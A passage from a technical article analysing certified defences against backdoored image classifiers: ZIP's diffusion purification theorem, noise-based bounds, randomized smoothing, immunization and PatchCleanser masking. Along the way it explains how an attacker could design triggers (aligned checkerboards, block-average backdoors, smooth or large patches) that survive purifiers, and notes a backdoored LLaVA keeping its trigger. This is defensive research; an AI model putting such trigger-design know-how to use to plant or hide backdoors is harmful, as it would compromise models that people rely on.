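where cₜ = (1 − ᾱₜ) · √(1 − βₜ₊₁) / √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁)

The bars around an image denote its length as a vector, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can multiply a vector's length.

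Corollary 3.2.1 describes the final image:

z₀ = y₀ + A†Ap + d₀, with A d₀ = 0

The purified image is thus the ideally purified image, plus the trigger's trace, plus an error that disappears under the blur.

To prove the theorem, Shi and colleagues write out one reverse step for each run and subtract. The fresh random noise is the same in both runs, so it cancels. They then apply A, which turns everything in the discarded part into zero, including any differences that have built up there. This leaves

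A zₜ₋₁ − A yₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Ap + cₜ₋₁ · A uₜ

The first term on the right is the expected difference, so the second is A dₜ₋₁. The bound follows because ‖A uₜ‖ is at most ‖A‖ · ‖uₜ‖. At the end of the process ᾱ₀ = 1, so c₀ = 0 and the corollary follows.

ZIP makes the same approximation at every step, and Shi and colleagues ask whether the errors could accumulate exponentially. They can't in the kept part, because each step overwrites it with the blurred photo, so the formula for A dₜ₋₁ doesn't contain A dₜ.

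This also makes a slip in the proof harmless. Shi and colleagues present the argument as an induction that starts from an error of zero, but both runs start from identical noise, so the initial error is −√ᾱ_T · A†Ap, where T is the number of steps. This error is only about 0.6% of the trigger's trace, and the next step overwrites it.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The proof of the lemma subtracts one Gaussian noise estimate from another and adds their variances, which is valid if the two estimates are independent. But the same network produces both estimates from nearly identical images, so they are strongly dependent. If they were independent, uₜ would have a larger variance than the original noise estimate, whereas Shi and colleagues need it to be much smaller. The theorem does not depend on the lemma's conclusion, because the bound uses only the length of uₜ and holds whether or not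 uₜ is Gaussian.

The size of uₜ matters more, and Shi and colleagues argue informally that it is likely to be small. They assume that triggers are subtle and unfamiliar to the diffusion network, and infer that a trigger is unlikely to "generate significant output". This argument doesn't quantify uₜ, and it doesn't cover triggers that are familiar objects, such as sunglasses.

A small response is also not obviously desirable. The formula for s shows that if the network's noise estimate does not change, the whole trace A†Ap goes into its estimate of the clean picture, as if the trigger were part of the scene. For the trace to count entirely as noise, the network's noise estimate would have to change by √(ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)) times the trace. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this factor is about 0.3 at step 500 and 3 at step 100. The assumption that makes the bound small therefore conflicts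 with the hope that the diffusion model will separate the trigger from the clean picture and remove it.

The factors in front of uₜ do little to reduce the bound. Shi and colleagues bound cₜ from above by an expression they call "a small value", but on the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, that expression is about 0.99 at the start of the reverse process and never falls below 0.5. The coefficient cₜ itself is about 0.99 at the start, 0.95 at step 500 and 0.32 at step 100, and reaches zero only at the end.

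They also note that ‖A‖ is small for average pooling. It is 1/4 for 4-by-4 blocks, but this is because the pooled picture has fewer pixels, and copying the averages back to full size multiplies the length by 4 again. Suppose the network's response is about 0.1 for each of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256 photo, for a total length of about 44. The bound early in the process is then about 11. This is an error of about 0.1 for each of the pooled picture's 12,288 values, the same size as the response.

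The theorem's proof also uses uₜ more broadly than the lemma, which defines it as the network's response to the trigger's trace alone. In the real run, the network receives an image that also contains every difference that has built up in the discarded part, and the proof uses uₜ for the response to both. The algebra still works if uₜ is the whole difference between the two noise estimates, but the reasons for expecting it to be small do not cover that case. A small change early in a diffusion process could lead the model to generate quite different details later.

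No part of the theorem limits those details. It bounds A dₜ, and A removes the discarded part before anything is measured. In the four-pixel example, the corollary allows any output of the form

(0.4 + q, 0.4 − q, −0.3 + r, −0.3 − r)

for a photo without a trigger, whatever the numbers q and r. The original has q = r = 0.1. With q = −0.1, the first pair of pixels comes out in reverse order. With q = 0.3, the output contains the pattern of the trigger (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). The choice is up to the diffusion model. This freedom matters most when two classes differ mainly in fine details.

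Shi and colleagues acknowledge that restoration may be weaker for highly specific images unlike the diffusion model's training data. They suggest using a more suitable model or fine-tuning the existing one on such images. Fine-tuning could work well, but it requires sample images, so the defense would no longer be zero-shot.

### What the corollary means for the classifier

Applying A to the corollary gives a simpler statement. The imaginary run has the right kept part, so A y₀ = Ax. The trace contributes Ap and the error contributes nothing. Therefore

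A z₀ = Ax + Ap = Ax′

Blurring the purified image gives the same result as blurring the poisoned one. This follows even more directly from the algorithm's last step, which outputs an ŝ constructed so that Aŝ = b, and it requires no assumption about Gaussian noise or the network's response to the trigger. Wang and colleagues had proved the same property for DDNM, where it is desirable because a restored photo should be consistent with the damaged one.

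For a purifier, this consistency is a weakness. Suppose a backdoored model f looks only at the blurred version of its input, so that f(z) = h(Az) for some function h. Then

f(z₀) = h(A z₀) = h(Ax′) = f(x′)

and the model gives the purified image exactly the label it gave the poisoned one. In the four-pixel example, such a model could answer "dog" whenever the average of the first two pixels is above 0.5. This average is 0.4 in the clean row. The trigger (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) raises it to 0.6, and it is 0.6 in every image that ZIP could produce from the triggered row. ASR would be the same before and after purification.

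Most classifiers also use fine detail, so this is a worst case, but a plausible one. A supplier who controls training could make the backdoor depend on block averages and let the rest of the model use the full picture, and the result for triggered photos would be the same.

The corollary's y₀ also needs some care. Shi and colleagues call it the ideally purified image, and introduce it as equal to the clean photo x. The proof establishes only that y₀ and x look the same after blurring. Even in the imaginary run, where the defender knows the trigger exactly, the diffusion model makes up the detail. It is still correct to write

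z₀ = x + A†Ap + d, with A d = 0

as long as d includes any mistakes in the invented detail. In this form, the corollary is equivalent to A z₀ = Ax′. Many procedures satisfy it, including some useless ones. A purifier that returns the poisoned photo untouched satisfies it, because x′ = x + A†Ap + (I − A†A)p, and the last term disappears under the blur. So does one that returns the blocky picture A†b. The corollary alone therefore cannot show that ZIP is better than no defence.

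The theorem and corollary don't involve the classifier f. To get from the corollary to their goal, f(z₀) = f(x), Shi and colleagues would need to show that the trace A†Ap and the error d₀ don't change f's output. They would have to show this for a model whose parameters the defender can't see and which the attacker may have trained.

### Triggers that the blur erases

ZIP does have a strong property for some triggers, which comes from the structure of the algorithm instead of the error bound. The photo enters the reverse process only through b. If Ap = 0, b is the same with and without the trigger, so the purified images have the same distribution and their total variation distance is 0. Every model, however it was backdoored, then gives each label with the same probability whether or not the photo had the trigger.

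This is perfect agreement and requires no assumption about the quality of the diffusion model. Whether the label is right still depends on how accurate the suspect model is on purified clean photos.

For all other triggers, every image that the theorem's version of ZIP produces from the clean photo has the block averages Ax, and every image it produces from the triggered photo has Ax + Ap. The two sets have no image in common, so the total variation distance between the output distributions is 1, the largest possible value. The distance stays at 1 however small Ap is, unless rounding the pixels to 256 levels hides the difference.

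Shi and colleagues base their claim that triggers consist mostly of fine detail on *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021). In that paper, Zeng, Park and colleagues broke images down into wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad to fine. Broad patterns dominate in natural images, but fine patterns were unusually strong in images with any of the triggers they examined. A detector that used only these frequencies recognised 98.5% of triggered images on average, although its training data contained none of those triggers.

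This supports the design of ZIP, but a trigger with strong fine patterns can have broad ones too. A white square, for example, has sharp edges, which are fine patterns, but it also brightens a whole region. The blur softens the edges and leaves most of the extra brightness.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that a trigger can work without fine patterns. They designed a smooth trigger and used it to poison a tenth of the training data for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The trigger then worked 97.25% of the time, while clean accuracy was 84.54%, compared with 85.50% for an unpoisoned model. Simply filtering the fine patterns out of random patches and ordinary pictures was less effective. The resulting triggers worked only about 76% of the time on average and reduced clean accuracy to about 76%.

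An attacker who isn't thinking about purifiers still has a reason to choose fine patterns. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fixed pattern that would stand out most from natural images under a limit on how far each pixel may change. If neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, as they assumed, the best pattern is a checkerboard of single pixels, because it makes neighbours differ as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images gave an attack success rate of up to 95.72%.

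The checkerboard is a two-dimensional version of (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). Any block with an even number of pixels per side contains as many raised pixels as lowered ones, so average pooling cancels the pattern, except where a pixel was already too close to black or white to change fully. If the attacker makes each square as large as a block and aligns the squares with the blocks, pooling leaves the checkerboard intact. Yang and colleagues also report that a simple modification keeps their attack effective against defences adapted to it.

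*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes ZIP as effective only against small triggers. The mathematics suggests that a trigger's coarseness matters more than its area. A fine checkerboard disappears even when it covers the whole photo, but a plain patch that fills a single block remains at full strength.

### The algorithm that Shi and colleagues tested

The tested version of ZIP differs from the one in the theorem in several ways. The most important is a confidence weight. Shi and colleagues recognise that the dropped term becomes harder to ignore as √ᾱₜ grows, so they rely less on the photo in later steps. Instead of ẑₜ, the reverse step uses

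z̃ₜ = (1 − ᾱₜ^λ) · ẑₜ + ᾱₜ^λ · zₜ

Here zₜ is the running image before the replacement, and λ is a number the defender chooses. With λ = 0, the photo has no influence. As λ grows without limit, the formula approaches the version in the theorem.

Shi and colleagues used λ = 2 against the blended overlay and λ = 10 against the two patch attacks. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, zₜ outweighs ẑₜ over roughly the last 180 noise levels when λ = 2 and the last 80 when λ = 10. In the final step, the guided image has a weight of at most about 0.1%.

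With this weight, the final step no longer forces the block averages to match the photo, so A z₀ = Ax′ need not hold. The diffusion model can change the kept part of the image, including the trigger's trace. The theorem does not cover this case, and its proof is hard to extend because it requires each step to overwrite the kept part completely. Choosing λ is also difficult in practice. Shi and colleagues say they choose it to achieve a good image-fidelity score, but their settings differ by attack, and a zero-shot defender does not know which attack to expect.

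For the CIFAR-10 tests, Shi and colleagues used both blurring and conversion to greyscale, and averaged the two guided images at each step. The greyscale copy keeps the brightness of every pixel, so it retains a black-and-white checkerboard that the blur would erase, and the checkerboard enters the guided image at half strength at each step. The guarantee for erased triggers therefore covers only those that both operations erase, such as a pattern of colours that averages to zero in each block and doesn't change the brightness of any pixel. For the traffic-sign and ImageNet photos, they used the blur alone.

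They also shortened the reverse process to 20 steps, each covering 50 noise levels. This change matters less because the final step still outputs an estimate of the clean picture. Without the confidence weight and the second operation, the block averages would therefore again match the photo exactly. But the coefficient cₜ is specific to the original step-by-step process.

A comparison in the supplement suggests that the confidence weight is important. Shi and colleagues ran DDNM, which enforces the block averages exactly, with the same blur, number of diffusion steps and noise schedule as ZIP. Against the blended overlay on ImageNet photos, the ASR was 93% after DDNM and 8% after ZIP. Shi and colleagues explain that DDNM restores the attack pattern along with the picture, as the corollary would predict. Blurring followed by DiffPure, which does not enforce the block averages, left an ASR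 of 14%.

ZIP and DDNM also differ slightly in how they compute the next noisy image, so this test does not isolate the confidence weight. But with an exact constraint, both methods must return an image with the same block averages as the poisoned photo. ZIP therefore most likely removed the overlay because it relaxed the constraint on which the corollary depends. Relaxing the constraint also lowered clean accuracy, which was 81% for ZIP and 85% for DDNM. Against a small patch, the two methods did about equally well, with an ASR of 8% for ZIP and 9% for DDNM.

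Relaxing the constraint does not always remove the trace. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a backdoored version of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, and found that trigger patterns, especially patches, were still recoverable after purification. In *Lite-BD* (2026), a sinusoidal wave trigger still had an ASR of 92% on CIFAR-10 after purification with ZIP.

Over its last noise levels, the tested version of ZIP behaves much like DiffPure. The diffusion model cleans up a noisy image that may still contain some of the trigger, with little further reference to the photo. Whether the trigger survives depends on how well the noise hides it and on what the diffusion model then rebuilds, so a proof for the tested algorithm would have to bound both.

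## Guarantees from added noise when the trigger is small

If a purifier first adds Gaussian noise to the whole image, the noise limits how well any later computation can distinguish a triggered photo from a clean one. This guarantee holds for every model, including one the attacker trained. The only property of the trigger that affects the guarantee's strength is how much it changes the image, so the guarantee is useful for very faint triggers but almost worthless for a bright patch.

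### How much the noise hides

Suppose a trigger changes the photo x to x + p, and the purifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The possible noisy images of the clean photo form a round cloud centred on x, and the trigger shifts the centre to x + p without changing the cloud's shape. The two clouds differ only in the direction of p, where they look like two bell curves with centres ‖p‖ apart. The trigger's length, ‖p‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values.

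The event that best separates the two cases is that the noisy image falls on the triggered side of the midpoint between x and x + p. Its probability is Φ(‖p‖/2σ) with the trigger and 1 − Φ(‖p‖/2σ) without it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The total variation distance is the difference between the two:

TV = 2Φ(‖p‖ / 2σ) − 1

Later processing cannot increase this distance, so the trigger can change the probability of any label by at most TV, whatever denoiser and classifier receive the noisy image. This holds even if the attacker knows σ and every detail of the purifier, as long as the noise is fresh each time.

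A sharper version takes into account how likely a label was to begin with. If a label has probability q for the clean photo, its probability for the triggered photo lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖p‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖p‖/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions apart. The same limits hold for averages over many photos, because the lower limit is a convex function of q and the upper one is concave. A defender can therefore turn measurements on clean photos into guarantees about triggered ones.

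The table gives examples for 32-by-32 colour images, which have 3,072 colour values, scaled here from 0 to 1. The noise is heavy, with σ = 0.5. The PA column assumes that CA is 90% after one noisy run, and the ASR column assumes that 1% of clean photos already receive the target label.

| Trigger | Length | TV | Lowest possible PA | Highest possible ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of length 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 61% | 9% |
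| 8/255 at every colour value | 1.74 | 0.92 | 1% | 88% |
| Full-contrast 3-by-3 patch | 5.20 | 0.9999998 | 0% | 100% |

"Small" here means a short distance, so a trigger that is hard to see is not necessarily small. A change of 8/255 is hard to see, at about 3% of the range from black to white, but its length accumulates over 3,072 values. A blended overlay is longer still. With α = 0.2 and a pattern that differs from the photo by 0.3 in a typical colour value, its length is about 3.3 and TV is 0.999. Reducing TV to 0.1 for the 3-by-3 patch would require a σ of about 21 times the range from black to white.

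These figures are worst cases over all models. The worst model measures how far its input lies in the direction p, and an attacker who controls training could approximate that model. A zero-shot defender can use the TV column immediately, but would need labelled clean photos to use the other two.

### Voting and certificates

Randomized smoothing uses the same limits to produce a certificate for one image. The defender adds fresh noise many times, queries the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, summarise the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed against adversarial examples. If the winning label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the winner stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

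R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The lower limit for the winner equals the upper limit for the runner-up at length R. R is about 1.16 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01.

The defender calculates R for the photo as received, without needing to know whether it carries a trigger. If the photo carries a trigger shorter than R, the clean original lies within R of the received photo and would have got the same label.

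In practice the defender must estimate the probabilities from samples, which limits R. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.9999, and R is then about 1.9. This radius covers a change of 8/255 at every colour value but not the patch. To cover the patch with the same number of queries, σ would have to be at least 1.36, and the model would still have to give all 100,000 copies the same label.

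### Denoising before classification

A model trained on sharp photos will usually do badly on images this noisy, and a defender with black-box access cannot retrain it. Denoised smoothing therefore passes the noisy image through a denoiser before it reaches the model. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the model together count as the classifier that receives the noisy image.

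A ready-made diffusion model can serve as the denoiser. *Beyond Classification* (2025) gives the conversion between diffusion steps and noise levels:

σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ

The defender adds noise of this strength, multiplies the result by √ᾱₜ and gives it to the diffusion model. σ = 0.5 becomes σ = 1 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so ᾱₜ must be 0.5. Ho and colleagues' schedule reaches that value at about step 259.

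The result is a zero-shot purifier with a guarantee of agreement. Unlike the theorem for ZIP, this guarantee does not depend on how the diffusion model behaves. It would hold even if the attacker had trained the diffusion model, although such a model could ruin the accuracy.

The practical difficulty is keeping the classifier accurate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* notes that running the reverse process step by step is slow and lets errors accumulate, so the denoised image can differ substantially from the clean one. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation of earlier diffusion methods. However, it requires training a model for the purpose, so it does not help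 someone who has to use a vendor's model.

### What DiffPure's theorems add

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the paper that introduced DiffPure, contains two theorems that later work often cites as support for purification. Theorem 3.1 shows that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, another measure of how much they differ, falls steadily as the forward process adds noise to both. For a single photo and trigger, the KL divergence is ‖p‖²/2σ², which shrinks as σ grows. The theorem establishes that the difference shrinks, but a defender also has to know how much remains at the step where the noising stops, which the TV formula gives.

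Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, note that Theorem 3.1 also does not guarantee that the rebuilt image belongs to the original class. In their example, the data cluster around 1 and −1. A point that starts near 1 can receive enough noise that the reverse process carries it to −1. The output looks like an ordinary data point but belongs to the wrong cluster. They call this "purification error".

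Theorem 3.2 bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖p‖ + √(1/ᾱₜ − 1) · C + a term for the size of the network's output

where C is slightly more than √(2d) for an image with d colour values. The first term is the full length of the trigger. A purifier that returned the triggered photo unchanged would therefore satisfy the bound. The second term is large too. For 32-by-32 colour images and 100 noising steps, it is about 27 on the scale from −1 to 1, where the full-contrast 3-by-3 patch has a length of 10.4.

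Later papers have improved on this theorem. *DiffSmooth* (2023) halves one of the constants by applying the reverse process directly to the scaled input, without the forward noise. *ADBM* (2024) proves that the expected distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most proportional to its purifier's training loss, so a perfectly trained purifier would remove the attack completely. However, the purifier is trained on adversarial examples made in advance, and a low loss on those doesn't guarantee a low loss on an unknown trigger. A purified image that is close to the clean one may also still be misclassified.

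### The cost of heavy noise

Adding more noise would cover larger triggers, but it also destroys the picture. Nguyen and colleagues show rebuilt versions of a photo of a panda with a bamboo stick. With the type of diffusion model used in DiffPure, fine details such as the stick start to disappear at σ = 4, and the panda is no longer recognisable at σ = 16. If these levels refer to the usual scale from −1 to 1, a full-contrast 9-by-9 patch on a 256-by-256 photo has a TV of 0.9999 at σ = 4 and still 0.67 at σ = 16, so the noise would make the panda unrecognisable well before it hid the patch.

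Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, measured this conflict on CIFAR-10, using adversarial examples against honestly trained classifiers. In each round, their purifier adds weak noise to one copy of the image and strong noise to another, denoises both and moves the image towards a combination of the two:

u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

Here u_c is the coarse picture rebuilt from strong noise, and u_f is the finer one rebuilt from weak noise. The target is u_f when γ = 1, and the formula exaggerates the difference between u_c and u_f when γ is above 1. The attacks changed each colour value by up to 8/255, or made a change of length up to 0.5 across the whole image.

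| γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, changes up to 8/255 | Accuracy, length up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 74% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 91% | 86% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 87% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 93% | 80% | 73% |
| 3.0 | 91% | 56% | 66% |

Relying more on the coarse picture lowered accuracy even under attack, because the classifier lost details needed to identify the object. Relying too much on the finer picture also lowered accuracy.

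The last two columns also show that the attack of length 0.5 did more damage than the 8/255 attack for every γ up to 2.0. The noise bound would not predict this, because an attack of length 0.5 is shorter than a change of 8/255 at every colour value, so noise hides it better. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the result to the shorter attack's smoother, more widely spread distortions, which the coarse picture corrects less fully. TARO's success against the 8/255 attack therefore seems to come from the diffusion model recognising fine, unnatural detail, which a trigger need not contain. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two rebuilt pictures raised accuracy against the shorter attack from 69% to 89% at γ = 1.5.

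Wesego and Rooshenas also tried an attack that makes broad changes in brightness and colour and is not limited to a fixed length. It reduced a standard DiffPure-style purifier to 0% accuracy. A version of TARO with an added model of attacks kept 90% accuracy, but that model was trained on adversarial examples, so the defence is no longer zero-shot.

### When the received photo bypasses the noise

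Nguyen and colleagues instead preserve the content by adding noise up to σ = 16 and then using the received photo to guide the rebuilding. Each reverse step moves the current image part of the way towards the received photo plus a small random offset. This keeps the panda recognisable even at σ = 16, but the noise bound no longer applies.

The reason is clearest with several noisy copies of the same photo. Averaging four independent copies with σ = 1 gives one copy with σ = 0.5, so a purifier that uses all four reveals as much about the trigger as one that uses a single cleaner copy. In general, k copies are worth one copy whose σ satisfies

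1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₖ²

If any copy has no added noise, the right-hand side is infinite, however noisy the others are, and TV can be 1 for any trigger. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for ZIP, which steers its reverse process with a blurred photo that has no added noise.

In NADD, the random offset adds very little noise. The settings that work best on CIFAR-10 have an offset length of around 0.6 at most, or about 0.01 per colour value across 3,072 values. If the guidance continues to the end of the reverse process, accuracy under attack drops almost to zero, because the diffusion model rebuilds the attacker's changes along with the picture. Nguyen and colleagues therefore stop the guidance early. Stopping it earlier improves accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images. When attacks changed each colour value by at most 4/255, NADD with tuned settings classified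 44.2% of attacked ImageNet photos correctly, against 42.2% for the best earlier purifier in their comparison.

They also prove a theorem about the image when the guidance stops. With suitable settings, this image lies within a chosen distance κ_max of the received photo with high probability. Staying this close is a weakness if the photo contains a trigger. If κ_max is 0.6 and the trigger is a patch of length 5.2, an image within 0.6 of the received photo is at least 4.6 away from the clean one. Only the unguided steps that follow could remove the patch, and the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also gives a minimum distance from the received photo, but only with a probability of at least 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps. For 38 steps, that is about 0.5%.

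TARO bypasses the noise differently. It adds noise to the copies it uses to build each target, but the image it gradually adjusts starts as the received photo. The algorithm does not ensure a minimum amount of noise between that photo and the final output.

The reverse process can be guided without losing the certificate if each use of the input has its own noise. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) treat guided denoising as a long sequence of noisy observations of the image. Each observation may depend on what the earlier ones revealed, and the method tracks the total information used to keep it within a fixed limit. With one guiding strategy, this improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. The guarantee still depends on the length of the change, so guidance makes better use of the noise but doesn't reduce the length of the change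 a bright patch makes.

### Agreement on the wrong label

The noise bound guarantees agreement with the purified clean photo, not correctness.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, separate the two issues in a procedure that they call immunization. They consider a model h whose output is a number between −1 and 1, such as a score for a loan application. At run time, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the input several times and averages the outputs, which gives a smoothed model h̃. Their Theorem 7.1 has two parts:

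|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d

The first part holds for any h, including a backdoored one. One inequality in the proof omits a cross term, but the result still holds for the averaged output because the TV formula implies a stronger bound. For two inputs a distance σ apart, the theorem bounds the difference in averaged output by 3.8, which is uninformative because outputs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. The TV formula gives a bound of 0.77.

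The second part of the theorem concerns correctness and assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance. For the 32-by-32 images with σ = 0.5, the added error is about 55 × L. This is below 2, the largest possible error, only if the true function could not go from −1 to 1 even between an all-black and an all-white image, and image classification does not meet that condition. The first part of the theorem does not depend on the second, so the defender can still measure the accuracy of h̃ on clean test data, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest.

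They warn that immunization offers no protection if the backdoor changes the input by much more than σ. They also describe how an attacker who knows σ could use error-correcting codes to make a backdoor tolerate the noise.

Goldwasser and colleagues make a more basic objection in their 2024 paper on mitigators. Smoothing produces the right label only if the model correctly labels most noisy copies of an input. An attacker targeting a specific input x* can train the model to mislabel the whole neighbourhood of x* with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. Their example is a model that screens tax returns and passes every return filed by people on a secret list. Those returns contain no trigger for the noise to mask. The paper's mitigators avoid this problem by querying the model at random points far from x*, which requires assumptions about the task.

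For images, an attacker could control the label of x* without affecting other photos by corrupting only the noisy images that lie closer to x* than to any other photo. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a 32-by-32 photo lie about 28 away from it, while two different photos may be only 17 apart if they differ by 0.3 in a typical colour value. Corrupting everything within 28 of x* could therefore affect many ordinary photos. The narrower attack avoids this because noisy copies of two photos that are 17 apart almost never fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between them.

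All of this is consistent with the table of PA limits. The 61% minimum for triggers of length 0.5 is an average over test photos, but the objection concerns a photo that the attacker picked. A model with 90% CA is wrong about some clean photos, and the attacker may have chosen which ones.

Ordinary data poisoning can also make a network consistently wrong around triggered inputs. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested networks that classified clothing or CIFAR-10 images and had learned to respond to patterns in the lower right corner. They measured how much the label varied across 250 noisy copies of each test image. Noise rarely changed the label when an image contained a working trigger, and it did so even less often for more successful triggers.

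A photo with a patch can therefore receive a large certified radius for the wrong label, so a large radius is not evidence that a photo is clean. If all 100,000 noisy copies of the patched church are classified as "dog", the certificate correctly guarantees "dog" for every image within 1.9 of the patched photo. With the full-contrast 3-by-3 patch, the clean photo is 5.2 away, so it may have a different label.

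### Adding noise during training as well

A certificate that compares a model with one the attacker did not influence has to cover the training data too. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction as one function whose inputs are all the training images, their labels and the test image. The method randomly changes some of these values, trains a classifier and records its prediction, then repeats this 10,000 times. Its output is the most common prediction.

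Their experiment used only 100 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with every pixel either black or white. The added noise had a 90% chance of leaving each value unchanged. For 36% of the test images, they guaranteed the correct label against any two changes to training pixels, training labels and test pixels combined. This guarantee does not cover even the simplest ordinary backdoor, which takes three changes because the attacker adds a one-pixel trigger to one training image, changes that image's label and adds the same pixel to the test image. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

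RAB applies smoothing to larger problems, including CIFAR-10. Weber and colleagues add noise to the training images, train many models on different noisy versions of the data and combine their predictions. If the attacker adds changes δ₁, …, δᵣ to r training images, the certificate holds when

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R

The total grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images. Fifty images with a trigger of length 0.5 give a total of 3.5, and fifty with the full-contrast 3-by-3 patch give about 37.

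RAB's guarantee also differs from a purifier's. It ensures that the prediction for a triggered test image would have been the same if the training images had not contained the trigger. Both cases use the same triggered test image and the training labels that the attacker assigned, so the guarantee does not ensure that the prediction matches the one for the clean image. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that training many neural networks takes a lot of computation and that their certificates cover only triggers of limited size.

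*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to text. A defender who receives a poisoned language model adds noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test inputs. According to the paper, noise reduces sharply curved decision boundaries, which make a model easier to attack. The results of Grosse and colleagues for images suggest otherwise, since the model's decisions were unusually stable around triggered inputs.

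The most general version so far is in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026). Its method certifies that a prediction will not change if the attacker alters the training set by at most R and the test input by at most ρ, each measured by its own distance. Training and testing can use different kinds of randomness. One option for training is Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the data among separate models that then vote, so each poisoned example affects at most one vote. Another is DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the updates. At test time, Gaussian noise added to the image protects against a trigger within the limit ρ.

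To combine these, the method uses a tool from differential privacy, the study of how much a random procedure reveals about its input. For each factor k, let δ(k) be the smallest number such that

Pr[event | original data] ≤ k · Pr[event | altered data] + δ(k)

holds for every event and every permitted alteration. With k = 1, δ is the largest total variation distance between the two cases. If a label has probability q on the original data, rearranging the inequality shows that its probability on the altered data is at least (q − δ(k))/k for every k. The defender can choose the k that gives the best result. With q = 0.9 and test-time noise σ equal to the length of the trigger, k = 1 gives 0.52 and the best k gives 0.61, the same value as the Neyman–Pearson limit. The curves δ(k) for training and testing can be combined numerically even when the two stages use different kinds of randomness.

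This method produced joint certificates in experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Like RAB, it requires the defender to run the training. A defender who queries a vendor's model controls only the noise on the test image. That defender can certify that a small trigger does not change the model's answer, but not that an honestly trained model would have given the same answer.

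## Guarantees from masking when the trigger is confined to a patch

Noise hides only faint triggers, but a mask, an opaque shape placed over part of the photo, hides a bright patch as completely as a faint one. Write x ⊙ m for photo x with mask m applied. If the triggered photo x′ differs from x only inside a patch, and m covers the whole patch, then

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

The total variation distance between the two masked photos is 0, so any model gives them the same label, even if an attacker trained it. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, and so doesn't know which mask to trust.

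### Double masking, step by step

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solved this problem for adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool an honestly trained classifier. Its method, double masking, needs only the classifier's predicted labels and an upper limit on the patch's size.

The defender first prepares square masks so that any patch of the assumed size fits inside at least one. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, masks of width p + s − 1 are enough, because a patch that extends past the right edge of one mask starts at or to the right of the next mask's left edge. For a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 photo, which covers about 2% of the photo, the masks in a 6-by-6 grid must be 64 pixels wide.

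The algorithm has three steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own and query the classifier. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one, and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all these two-mask labels match the dissenting label, return it.
3. If no dissenting label passes, return the most common label from step 1.

The guarantee depends on two-mask correctness, which means that the classifier gives the clean label on the clean photo under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If this holds, the algorithm returns the clean label for every patch of the assumed size, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever it looks like.

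To see why, let m* be a mask that covers the patch. This mask removes the whole trigger, so the condition ensures that the model predicts the clean label under m* alone and under m* with any other mask. A wrong label therefore cannot be unanimous in step 1. It cannot pass step 2 either, because adding m* as the second mask restores the clean label. Step 3 could return a wrong label only if that label were the most common one, which would make m* a dissenter. But step 2 would then have already returned the clean label, because every two-mask prediction that includes m* is clean.

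This is a guarantee of correctness, and it holds even if the attacker knows the masks, the algorithm and the model.

### An example with nine masks

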